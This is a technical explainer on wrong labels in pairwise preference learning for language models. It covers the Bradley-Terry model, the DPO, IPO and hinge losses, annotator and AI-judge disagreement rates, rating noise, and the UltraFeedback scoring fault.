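# Wrong Labels in Pairwise Preference Learning: What Happens When the Better Response Is Rejected, and Whether Ratings Help

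## How models learn from comparisons, and what counts as a wrong label

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks one as better. Developers collect many of these judgements and adjust the model so that responses like the winners become more probable and responses like the losers less probable. Sometimes the annotator marks the worse response as better, and training then pushes the model away from the better one.

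Comparisons became the usual form of feedback because researchers thought they were easier to give than ratings and more consistent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and agents for Atari games on human judgements of video clips one or two seconds long. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. When they tested both forms of feedback, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither form was consistently better on Atari. That test used error-free synthetic feedback, so it is evidence about how easily a network learns from each form, but hardly any about how reliable people are. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite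 older psychological experiments to support the view that comparing takes less mental effort than rating. Researchers went on to use comparisons for text as well, where it is less settled that they are more reliable than ratings.

### The preference pair and the Bradley-Terry model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with each sentence starting with the letter g. One response opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and starts every sentence with g. The other opens with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Both are passable verse, but only the first does what the prompt asks. The prompt and the two poems become a preference pair once somebody labels one poem chosen and the other rejected. If the label marks the worse poem as chosen, it is a flipped label, and the share of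 flipped labels in a dataset is its flip rate, ε. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in the pair. Lambert notes that both responses can be correct, or both wrong.

To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some assumption about how quality turns into choices. Nearly everyone starts from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden number, its reward r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends on the difference:

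P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Chess ratings use the same idea. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this preference model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

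### From labels to a loss

The older way to use that loss is to train a reward model: a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for each response. For one preference pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

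Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, needs a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. It also needs a number β, which sets how heavily drift from the reference model counts against the reward. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and p₀(y) for the probability under the reference model. For any reward r, the model that strikes the best balance between reward and drift has a known form:

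p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be solved for the reward, giving r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is the margin:

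m = β × ( log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) )

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), the reward-model loss with the margin in place of the score difference.

The margin m measures how strongly the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model it started from. It is zero at the start, when the two models are identical. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10, the margin is 2, which implies an 88% chance that the chosen response wins. With β at 0.5, a total shift of 4 rather than 20 would produce the same margin. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off. Neither loss accounts for uncertainty about the label. If the two responses are swapped, m changes sign and training pushes the model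 in the opposite direction.

### Why a good response gets rejected

Sometimes the annotator makes a mistake, such as skimming the goldfish poems, overlooking the rule about the letter g, and picking the wrong one. Such mistakes don't necessarily become rarer as the better response becomes more obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so under this assumption the error rate has a floor of 5%. Plain Bradley-Terry has no floor. With a reward gap of 5, it predicts that the worse response wins 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the floor is included. A model fitted to many such labels without the floor would infer a gap of about 2.8 instead of 5.

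An annotator can also read carefully and still pick the worse response, because the choice is partly random. If two poems both obey the rule but one has a slightly clumsier rhyme, the annotator may prefer the clumsier one on some days. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this randomness. At a gap of 1, the better response loses 27% of the time. These losses don't mislead a learner with enough data, because it infers the size of the gap from how often the better response loses. With one label per pair, it has to estimate that rate from similar pairs.

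In some pairs, the two responses are almost equally good. If the annotator has to reject one, the label gives little information about the quality of either. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a method for correcting doubtful labels during training, puts such pairs in a separate class, alongside pairs in which both responses are similarly bad. Christiano and colleagues let their annotators call two clips equally good, and training then counted the pair as half a win for each. Gao and colleagues note that annotators of text usually cannot declare a tie. Some early projects collected graded answers on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. According to Lambert, these too became a binary signal for the reward model, so slight and strong preferences received the same label.

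*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on simulated robots, combines all of this in one artificial annotator. The annotator discards pairs in which both clips are poor. If the true rewards differ by less than a threshold, it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws a winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities and then, with a fixed probability, reverses the result. The experimenters could switch on one imperfection at a time. On a hard walking task with a four-legged robot, an annotator that declared ties was more useful than one that always named the truly better clip, so forcing a choice between nearly equal clips can be unhelpful even when the choice is correct.

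### What one label can reveal

Researchers can't control the causes separately in real data. The dataset records only which response was chosen and which was rejected, whether the annotator misclicked, wavered between the two or saw no difference between them. A calculation shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. Suppose an annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model but then, one time in ten, clicks on the opposite of the intended response.

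| Reward gap | Better response loses, without slips | Better response loses, with slips | Share of the losses with slips that a slip caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 11% | 94% |

When the gap is 2 and the better response loses, an observer who knew the gap exactly should still consider chance a slightly more likely explanation than a mistake. A loss clearly indicates a mistake only when the losing response is far better than the other. In practice, observers also don't know the gap.

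*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well any method can detect reversed labels. If a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed beforehand, even the best possible test, given the true margin d, errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). That is 50% for a perfect tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of order log n. For 100,000 pairs that is about 11.5, a gap at which the worse response would win about once in 100,000 tries. If a fixed share of the pairs has smaller, bounded margins, the chance of finding exactly the reversed labels goes to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. Most datasets presumably contain fewer reversals than the even odds assumed here. Guessing "correct" every time would then be right for most labels,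 but it would find no wrong ones.

The label also leaves out absolute quality. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, observe that two good responses, two poor ones, or a good and a poor one can all produce the same label. If the quality of each response were known, the model should be trained to imitate both when both are good and to forget both when both are poor. DPO instead increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the other in every case.

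### Better by whose standard

Calling a label flipped requires a standard for which response was better, such as an expert's verdict, a majority of annotators, a stronger model, or a rating. Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as the judgment of domain experts, and cite disagreement rates of 19–37% for crowd workers. In their own experiments, the ground truth was a reward model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained on the human preference pairs from the same two datasets they were studying. Any systematic error in those pairs could carry over into the reward model's judgments. This does little harm in a controlled experiment, which needs only a fixed standard, but it would matter much more for a claim about what people actually want.

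Researchers also count wrong labels differently, so flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. Gao and colleagues count every label that goes against the gold reward, whether a slip or chance produced it. Luo and colleagues call a label "flipped" only if it reverses the choice the annotator would otherwise have reported, so a label they call clean may still favour the worse response. For the annotator in the table, at a gap of 2, the flip rate is 20% by Gao and colleagues' count and 10% by Luo and colleagues'.

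A majority vote has a different weakness because it counts the minority's preference as an error when people differ in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences over response style.

The standard used to judge a dataset's labels can change how many of them count as wrong. UltraFeedback is a widely used open collection of responses rated by an AI judge, and its binarized version reduces those ratings to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, re-scored 500 of its pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a safety scorer agreed on only 45.2%. An unrelated standard would agree about half the time, so 45.2% shows mild opposition at most. Still, many labels that are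 right when judged by general helpfulness count as flipped when judged by safety.

A negative rating gap, where the rejected response has a higher rating than the chosen one, can reveal a flipped label. This check cannot find flips in UltraFeedback because the labels were derived from the ratings. As Lambert describes the procedure, the highest-rated response became the chosen one and was paired with a lower-rated response picked at random, so the gap is always positive and any error in the ratings carries over into the labels. Argilla, a company that makes annotation tools, found such errors when it sorted the chosen responses by score. Some had the top rating of 10 but a highly negative written critique, and the company narrowed the problem down to roughly 2,000 examples. Those pairs would still pass the rating check as correctly labelled.

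## How often the better response loses, and why

Researchers can rarely count flipped labels directly, because they would need to know which response was truly better. Instead, they count disagreements between two people, between a person and an AI judge, or between a reward model and human labels. Gao and colleagues compiled such figures from earlier papers and called them noise rates.

| Source of the labels | Task | Disagreement |
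|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena, questions from website visitors | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
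| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT answers | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The range for people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench. Two people agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. Gao and colleagues attribute the votes to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues collected them from experts, so hurried, cheap labour is not the obvious explanation for the disagreement. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, agreed with people 85% of the time excluding ties, slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

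The difference between 19% and 37% therefore comes from how ties are counted. If one annotator calls a tie and another picks a side, neither has necessarily rejected a better response. Such cases are common. Five people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs ties, and on the other 57 they agreed with an AI judge's ranking 72% of the time.

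AI judges don't always use the tie option as people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge the pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, and GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn conversations. When both the user and GPT-4.1 picked a winner, they disagreed in 1,102 of 3,400 cases (32%). Some of those disagreements are probably close calls that GPT-4.1 should have declared ties.

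Agreement also depends on how clear the criterion is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed on only 56% of pairs. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used fixed criteria to choose among four labels. All three chose the same label on 70 of 100 comparisons, compared with about six expected by chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of three human raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies from dementia-care dialogues.

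### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Suppose two annotators each independently pick the worse response with probability e. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%.

*Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of a summarization dataset with the judgments of human annotators and two language models. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which the paper interprets as roughly 25–45% noise. But if the two sides in each comparison made equal and independent errors, each side's error rate would be 14–31%.

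Assuming that annotators err independently is optimistic, though. When two annotators are both persuaded by a fluent but false response, they agree and are both wrong. The disagreement rate can therefore understate the error rate as well as overstate it, and counting disagreements can't show which has happened.

A majority vote is easier for an AI judge to match than a single person's choice, because it averages out some of the individual noise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, while two individuals agreed on 56%. A fairer test removes one annotator at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. The judge did at least as well as the excluded person in 84.1% of those comparisons, which is still a good result, although people barely agree on this task.

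Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ, for example over length, and then each label can be right for the person who gave it. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, leaving out those where everyone had only a slight preference or saw a tie. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2, where three to five people did. Length was the most frequent cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the divergent MultiPref pairs they examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Factual mistakes and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

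Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste between people from the comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Each comparison was between two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

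If every change was a full reversal, the formula above gives an error rate of 20% overall, 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Some participants may have moved only to "about the same", which would lower those figures, and with 75 comparisons the 68% could easily be off by ten points. The result still suggests a limit on how well anything can predict a single human label, since even a judge that knew each person's settled preference would match only about 85% of the strong choices. An AI judge with access to the user's personal information matched 59.6%, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%, so human inconsistency can explain only part of their disagreement with users.

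### Slips, close calls and biases

Gao and colleagues simulated wrong labels with three artificial annotators. One reverses the correct label with a fixed probability, regardless of how much the two responses differ in quality.

Another artificial annotator becomes less reliable as the gap narrows. It follows the Bradley-Terry model with an added temperature γ, choosing the better response with probability σ(gap/γ). At a gap of 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 raises the better response's chance of losing from 27% to 38%. The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the annotator. To flip 20% of the labels, Gao and colleagues needed a γ of 0.9 on summaries but only 0.53 on dialogues. With γ at 0.9, the annotator would have flipped between 25% and 30% of the dialogue labels, assuming the two reward scales are comparable. A project that samples both responses from the same model gets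 many pairs whose responses are close in quality, so it should expect more flips even from its best annotators.

The remaining annotator rates each response with some random error and prefers the one with the higher rating, so it also errs mostly when the two responses are close in quality. Gao and colleagues trained models on all three kinds of label and found that they did similar harm when the same share of labels was flipped.

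Real annotators, unlike these three, make errors that depend on what a response contains. Zheng and colleagues showed this with the AI judges of 2023. They sampled two answers to the same question from GPT-3.5 and showed them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Because both answers came from one model, many pairs were close in quality, and a preference for the first position could decide the verdict. To deal with this, they asked in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

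A judge's preference for length can override a real difference in quality. In another test, 23 answers that contained a list were each padded with a reworded copy of that list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. On math problems, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve by itself. When it also saw a reference solution, it accepted an incorrect answer in 3 of 20.

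Those models are long out of date, but AI judges still have biases of this kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the automatic judges chose the personalized answer substantially more often than users did. When the personalized answer was written with ordinary instructions for using the personal information, users slightly favoured the answer written without that information, by 41.9% to 38.7%.

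Human annotators also give some errors too little weight. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked annotators for an overall quality score and a list of specific errors, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Annotators with these priorities could consistently reject an honest refusal in favor of a confident fabrication, and they would agree with one another.

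*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of annotator disagreement and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. In preference training, random flips on similar pairs partly cancel out as the dataset grows, but a length bias consistently favours longer responses, so the model learns it more reliably from a larger dataset.

### Careless and inconsistent raters

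Some annotators hardly read the responses. If one annotator in ten always clicks at random, the pooled labels look the same as if every annotator clicked at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Distinguishing the two cases requires records of who gave which label, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 included only labels aggregated across annotators.

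Projects that keep such records can screen annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of six annotators, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with each other. Screening by agreement, however, also removes careful annotators with unusual taste.

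*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. Because they rated single prompts rather than choosing between two responses, 18.6% is not a flip rate for preference pairs. The paper does not show that the verdicts after filtering are correct, and it leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

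Their evidence does show that dropping inconsistent raters shifts the ratings. In the analysis, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this 13-point difference as the shift that filtering causes, but if the groups are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about half as much. Part of the difference may also arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency filter could therefore favour severe raters whether or not they are more careful.

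Individual cases of inconsistent rating are easier to interpret. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, one annotator scored the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The exchange was "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

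Carelessness would explain much of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. They think many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. That seems right for a greeting, since there is hardly anything to have an opinion about. It is less clearly a problem for pairs with an obvious winner, and the researchers accept that many of those judgements probably rest on stable preferences. But their data don't rule out that a person who passes an attention check still reads the next prompt too quickly, a possibility that theories of limited attention treat formally.

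### How noisy ratings become flipped labels

Like UltraFeedback's labels, HelpSteer2's can come from separate ratings of each response. Annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences in score. Rating errors then cause label errors at a rate we can predict with a short calculation.

Let the better response have a true rating that is g points above the other's. Each observed rating equals the true one plus random noise with standard deviation s. The observed rating gap then has an average of g. Its variance is 2s², because the noise in the two ratings adds up, as Gao and colleagues note for their artificial rater. If the noise is normally distributed, the worse response comes out ahead with probability

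Φ(−g / (√2 · s))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging the ratings of four independent raters halves s, which has the same effect as doubling the true gap. With s at 0.8 points, the results are as follows.

| True gap | Flipped, one rater | Flipped, average of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 19% | 4% |
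| 1.5 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.02% |

The same raters can produce a nearly clean dataset or a very noisy one, depending on which responses the developers pair up. Using four raters helps most when the gap in quality between the two responses is moderate. When the gap is only a quarter of a point, four raters still get a third of the labels wrong, but these errors matter little because the responses are almost equally good.

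The formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. If one strict rater scores both responses, the strictness lowers both ratings and cancels out. If different people score them, differences in strictness add to the noise. When all raters share a bias, averaging their ratings can make reversals more common. If every rater adds a point to the longer response, and the shorter one is truly better by half a point, a single rater reverses the order 67% of the time. The average of four raters reverses it 81% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes puts the better response ahead.

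Whole-number scales add ties. Suppose two responses have true ratings of 3.5 and 3.0, with the same noise, and each score is rounded to the nearest point. About 50% of such pairs come out in the right order, 20% in the wrong order and 30% tied. Breaking the ties at random flips 35% of the labels, while discarding them leaves 28% of the remaining labels flipped. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, found pairs in UltraFeedback whose chosen and rejected responses had identical scores.

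Picking the top-rated response out of several also creates a rating gap in the dataset, even when the responses are equally good. With four such responses and s at 0.8, the highest of their noisy ratings will exceed the average of the other three by about 1.1 points.

### The scoring fault in UltraFeedback

Not all rating errors follow a normal distribution. Argilla found that UltraFeedback gave top overall scores to some responses with highly negative critiques. This kind of error can make a very poor response the chosen one against almost any competitor. Under the formula above, an error that large would be practically impossible.

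After finding the first few hundred examples, Argilla reported the fault to UltraFeedback's maintainers and to the Hugging Face team that had trained the Zephyr model on the faulty scores. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the Hugging Face team ran another experiment to check Argilla's proposed fix.

Argilla fixed the problem by ignoring the overall score and choosing the response with the highest average of UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. This changed the chosen response in about half of the cases, far more than the roughly 2,000 faulty examples could explain. It does not mean that half the original labels were wrong, because the average of four ratings is a different standard from a single overall score, and when several responses have similar ratings, a small change in method can change the winner.

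Argilla released Notus, a model trained on the new labels, on 1 December 2023, while work on correcting the original scores was still under way. Notus differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%. Replacing about half of the chosen responses made little difference to either score, as one would expect if most of the replacements were close in quality to the originals.

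## What training does to a good response that was rejected

Swapping the labels on two responses of similar quality has little effect, but swapping them when one response is clearly better can affect the model more than several correct labels combined. This follows from the gradient of the loss.

### How hard each pair pulls

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one preference pair, the DPO loss −log σ(m) equals log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to the margin is

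−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −σ(−m)

The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through log p(chosen) and log p(rejected). Write ∇ for the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. By the chain rule, the pair then contributes this much to the training step:

β × σ(−m) × ( ∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected) )

The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight σ(−m) is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. A pair therefore changes the model most when its label contradicts the model's current preference, and barely changes it when the two agree.

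Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without the weight could make the language model degenerate. Training a reward model with the logistic loss applies the same weight, computed from the difference in scores instead of the margin.

Suppose the model rightly favours the better response by 2. With a correct label, m is 2 and training on the pair increases that preference with weight σ(−2) = 0.12. With a flipped label, m is −2 and training reduces the preference with weight σ(2) = 0.88, so one flipped label cancels about seven correct ones.

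Now take many similar pairs with clear-cut preferences, so that the better response loses only when a label is flipped. Let d be the margin in favour of the better response. The average push towards the better response is

(1 − ε) × σ(−d) − ε × σ(d) = σ(−d) − ε

because σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1. Flips therefore subtract a constant from the push. It reaches zero when d = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which for a flip rate of 10% is ln 9, or about 2.2.

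| Lead of the better response (d) | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push with 10% flips | Share of all pull that comes from flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 69% |

At the balance point, the model gives the better response a 90% chance of winning, which is how often it wins in the data. On average, flips make the model less confident, but it still ranks the better response higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The balance point is 1.4 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.4 at 40%.

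Luo and colleagues tested whether a strongly contradicted pair is probably a mistake by training a language model on preferences, some of which had been randomly flipped. At most half of the pairs that the model's margins flagged as suspicious had been flipped. A model that ignored every contradicted pair would therefore learn nothing from the unflipped ones among them.

### When each pair has only one label

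The balance at ln 9 depends on correct labels offsetting the flipped ones. In most datasets, each pair has only one label. If that label is flipped, only similar pairs can counteract it, through shared parameters.

That resistance weakens during training. At first, the model mostly learns what the pairs have in common, and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. Once it fits the correct pairs well, their weights shrink, and the flipped pairs contribute a growing share of the gradient, as the last column of the table shows. A large model can then lower its loss further by learning each flipped pair as an exception. This doesn't have to conflict with the rest of the data, because the wording of the two responses is usually unique to that pair.

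The logistic loss also sets no limit on how far this goes, because −log σ(m) on a single pair keeps falling as m grows. Suppose a push at full weight moves the margin by 1, and the model starts out favouring the better response by 2. Training repeatedly on that one flipped pair reverses the model's preference in three steps, and after eight more the model favours the worse response by 2. Doubling that margin to 4 takes about fifty further steps. Most of the damage happens early, and early stopping helps only if it comes before the reversal.

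Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but the data contain only one label for the pair. Whichever response that label favors then wins 100% of the time in the data. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting language model therefore gives the loser a probability of zero, even if the loser is A.

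The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't prevent this, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. One time in five, the response whose probability drops to zero is A, the one most people prefer. Collecting three labels per pair only partly solves the problem. If the labels are independent, all three agree 52% of the time, and the preference again looks certain.

No real training run reaches this optimum. Developers use small learning rates and often go through the data only once. Nvidia made a single pass over 160,000 pairs in the DPO stage for its 340-billion-parameter model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) still describes overfitting when DPO training ran long enough, and improvement on one benchmark usually came with declines on others.

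Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, took the SPPO model, which had already been trained on UltraFeedback, and trained it on UltraFeedback again with a round of DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.6% to 40.6%, or from 55.6% to 52.8% after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, its score fell from 47.6 to 40.4. Its MT-Bench score stayed at 8.4, and its average on six academic benchmarks rose by one point. Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the losses, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the overfitting, if any, came from memorizing flipped labels.

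### Losses that stop at a finite margin

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), to keep the drift penalty effective even when every label looks certain. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as a squared distance, which in the notation used here is

(m − ½)²

The loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5. Beyond that point it rises again, so training pulls the margin back. A flipped label still reverses the model's preference if nothing else counteracts it, but only up to a margin of 0.5. At that margin, the odds of the worse response against the better one are e⁵, or about 150, times what they are under the reference model when β is 0.1, and only 2.7 times when β is 0.5. Under the logistic loss, this factor is unbounded for every β.

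Zhao, Joshi and colleagues had earlier used a hinge loss, which they describe in *SLiC-HF* (2023). Its ranking term is

max(0, δ − log p(chosen) + log p(rejected))

Here δ is a target gap, set to 1 in the paper. Each pair pushes the gap wider with constant strength until the chosen response leads by δ, and then has no effect. The formula contains neither a reference model nor β. A separate term keeps the model close to where it started by rewarding it for reproducing a reference text.

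The table compares the three losses. Its last column repeats the earlier calculation for many similar pairs, leaving out the hinge loss's separate term. The hinge gap is a plain difference in log-probability, so its size can't be compared with the other two margins.

| Loss | Push from one pair | End point of a single flipped pair | Balance point with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | σ(−m) | Worse response leads without limit | Better response leads by 2.2 |
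| Squared (IPO) | 1 − 2m | Worse response leads by 0.5 | Better response leads by 0.4 |
| Hinge (SLiC), δ = 1 | 1 below the target gap, 0 above it | Worse response leads by 1 | Better response leads by 1 |

With the hinge loss, the balance point is the same for any flip rate below 50%, because the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones at every gap smaller than δ. With the squared loss, flips lower the balance point in proportion to the flip rate, here from 0.5 to 0.4.

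IPO and SLiC both still train on a pair that contradicts the model. The gradient of IPO's squared loss even grows with the contradiction, whereas the weight in DPO never exceeds 1. But both losses limit how far memorizing a flipped label can move the model. Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO only on artificial problems with a handful of possible responses, where IPO avoided the overfitting. A later section covers a separate family of losses that explicitly allow for a share of wrong labels.

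### Good responses that lose a close call

Training can also teach a model to avoid a good response when the label is correct. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses that a judge scored 9 and 8 out of 10. The dataset contains only this pair, with the 9 preferred. At the optimum, the model always produces the 9 and never the 8, although the 8 is nearly as good.

The example assumes that the model can give only these two answers and trains until it fits the label perfectly, but the mechanism doesn't depend on these assumptions. DPO applies the same initial weight of 0.5 whether the scores are 9 and 8 or 9 and 1, because the label doesn't contain the size of the gap.

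Flipping the label on the close pair would lose only one point, but training pushes the model away from a good response whichever of the two is rejected.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* had described this a year earlier as the unnecessary "unlearning" of high-quality rejected responses. Most of Nvidia's preference data was synthetic, and a reward model chose the preferred response. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were far worse, but DPO widened the gap in both cases. Nvidia added a training stage that accounts for how much worse the rejected response is. A later section covers this use of ratings.

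Zhang, Liu and colleagues also looked for unlearning in a trained model. They took rejected responses with a score of 5 or more from UltraFeedback's test set and measured the average log-probability that Qwen2-7B-Instruct assigned to them before and after DPO. It fell substantially. The model had not trained on these responses, so DPO had also lowered the probability of responses similar to the ones rejected in training. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers became worse, because it may have shifted to better responses. The fall was much smaller when the researchers trained the model to aim for a stated score.

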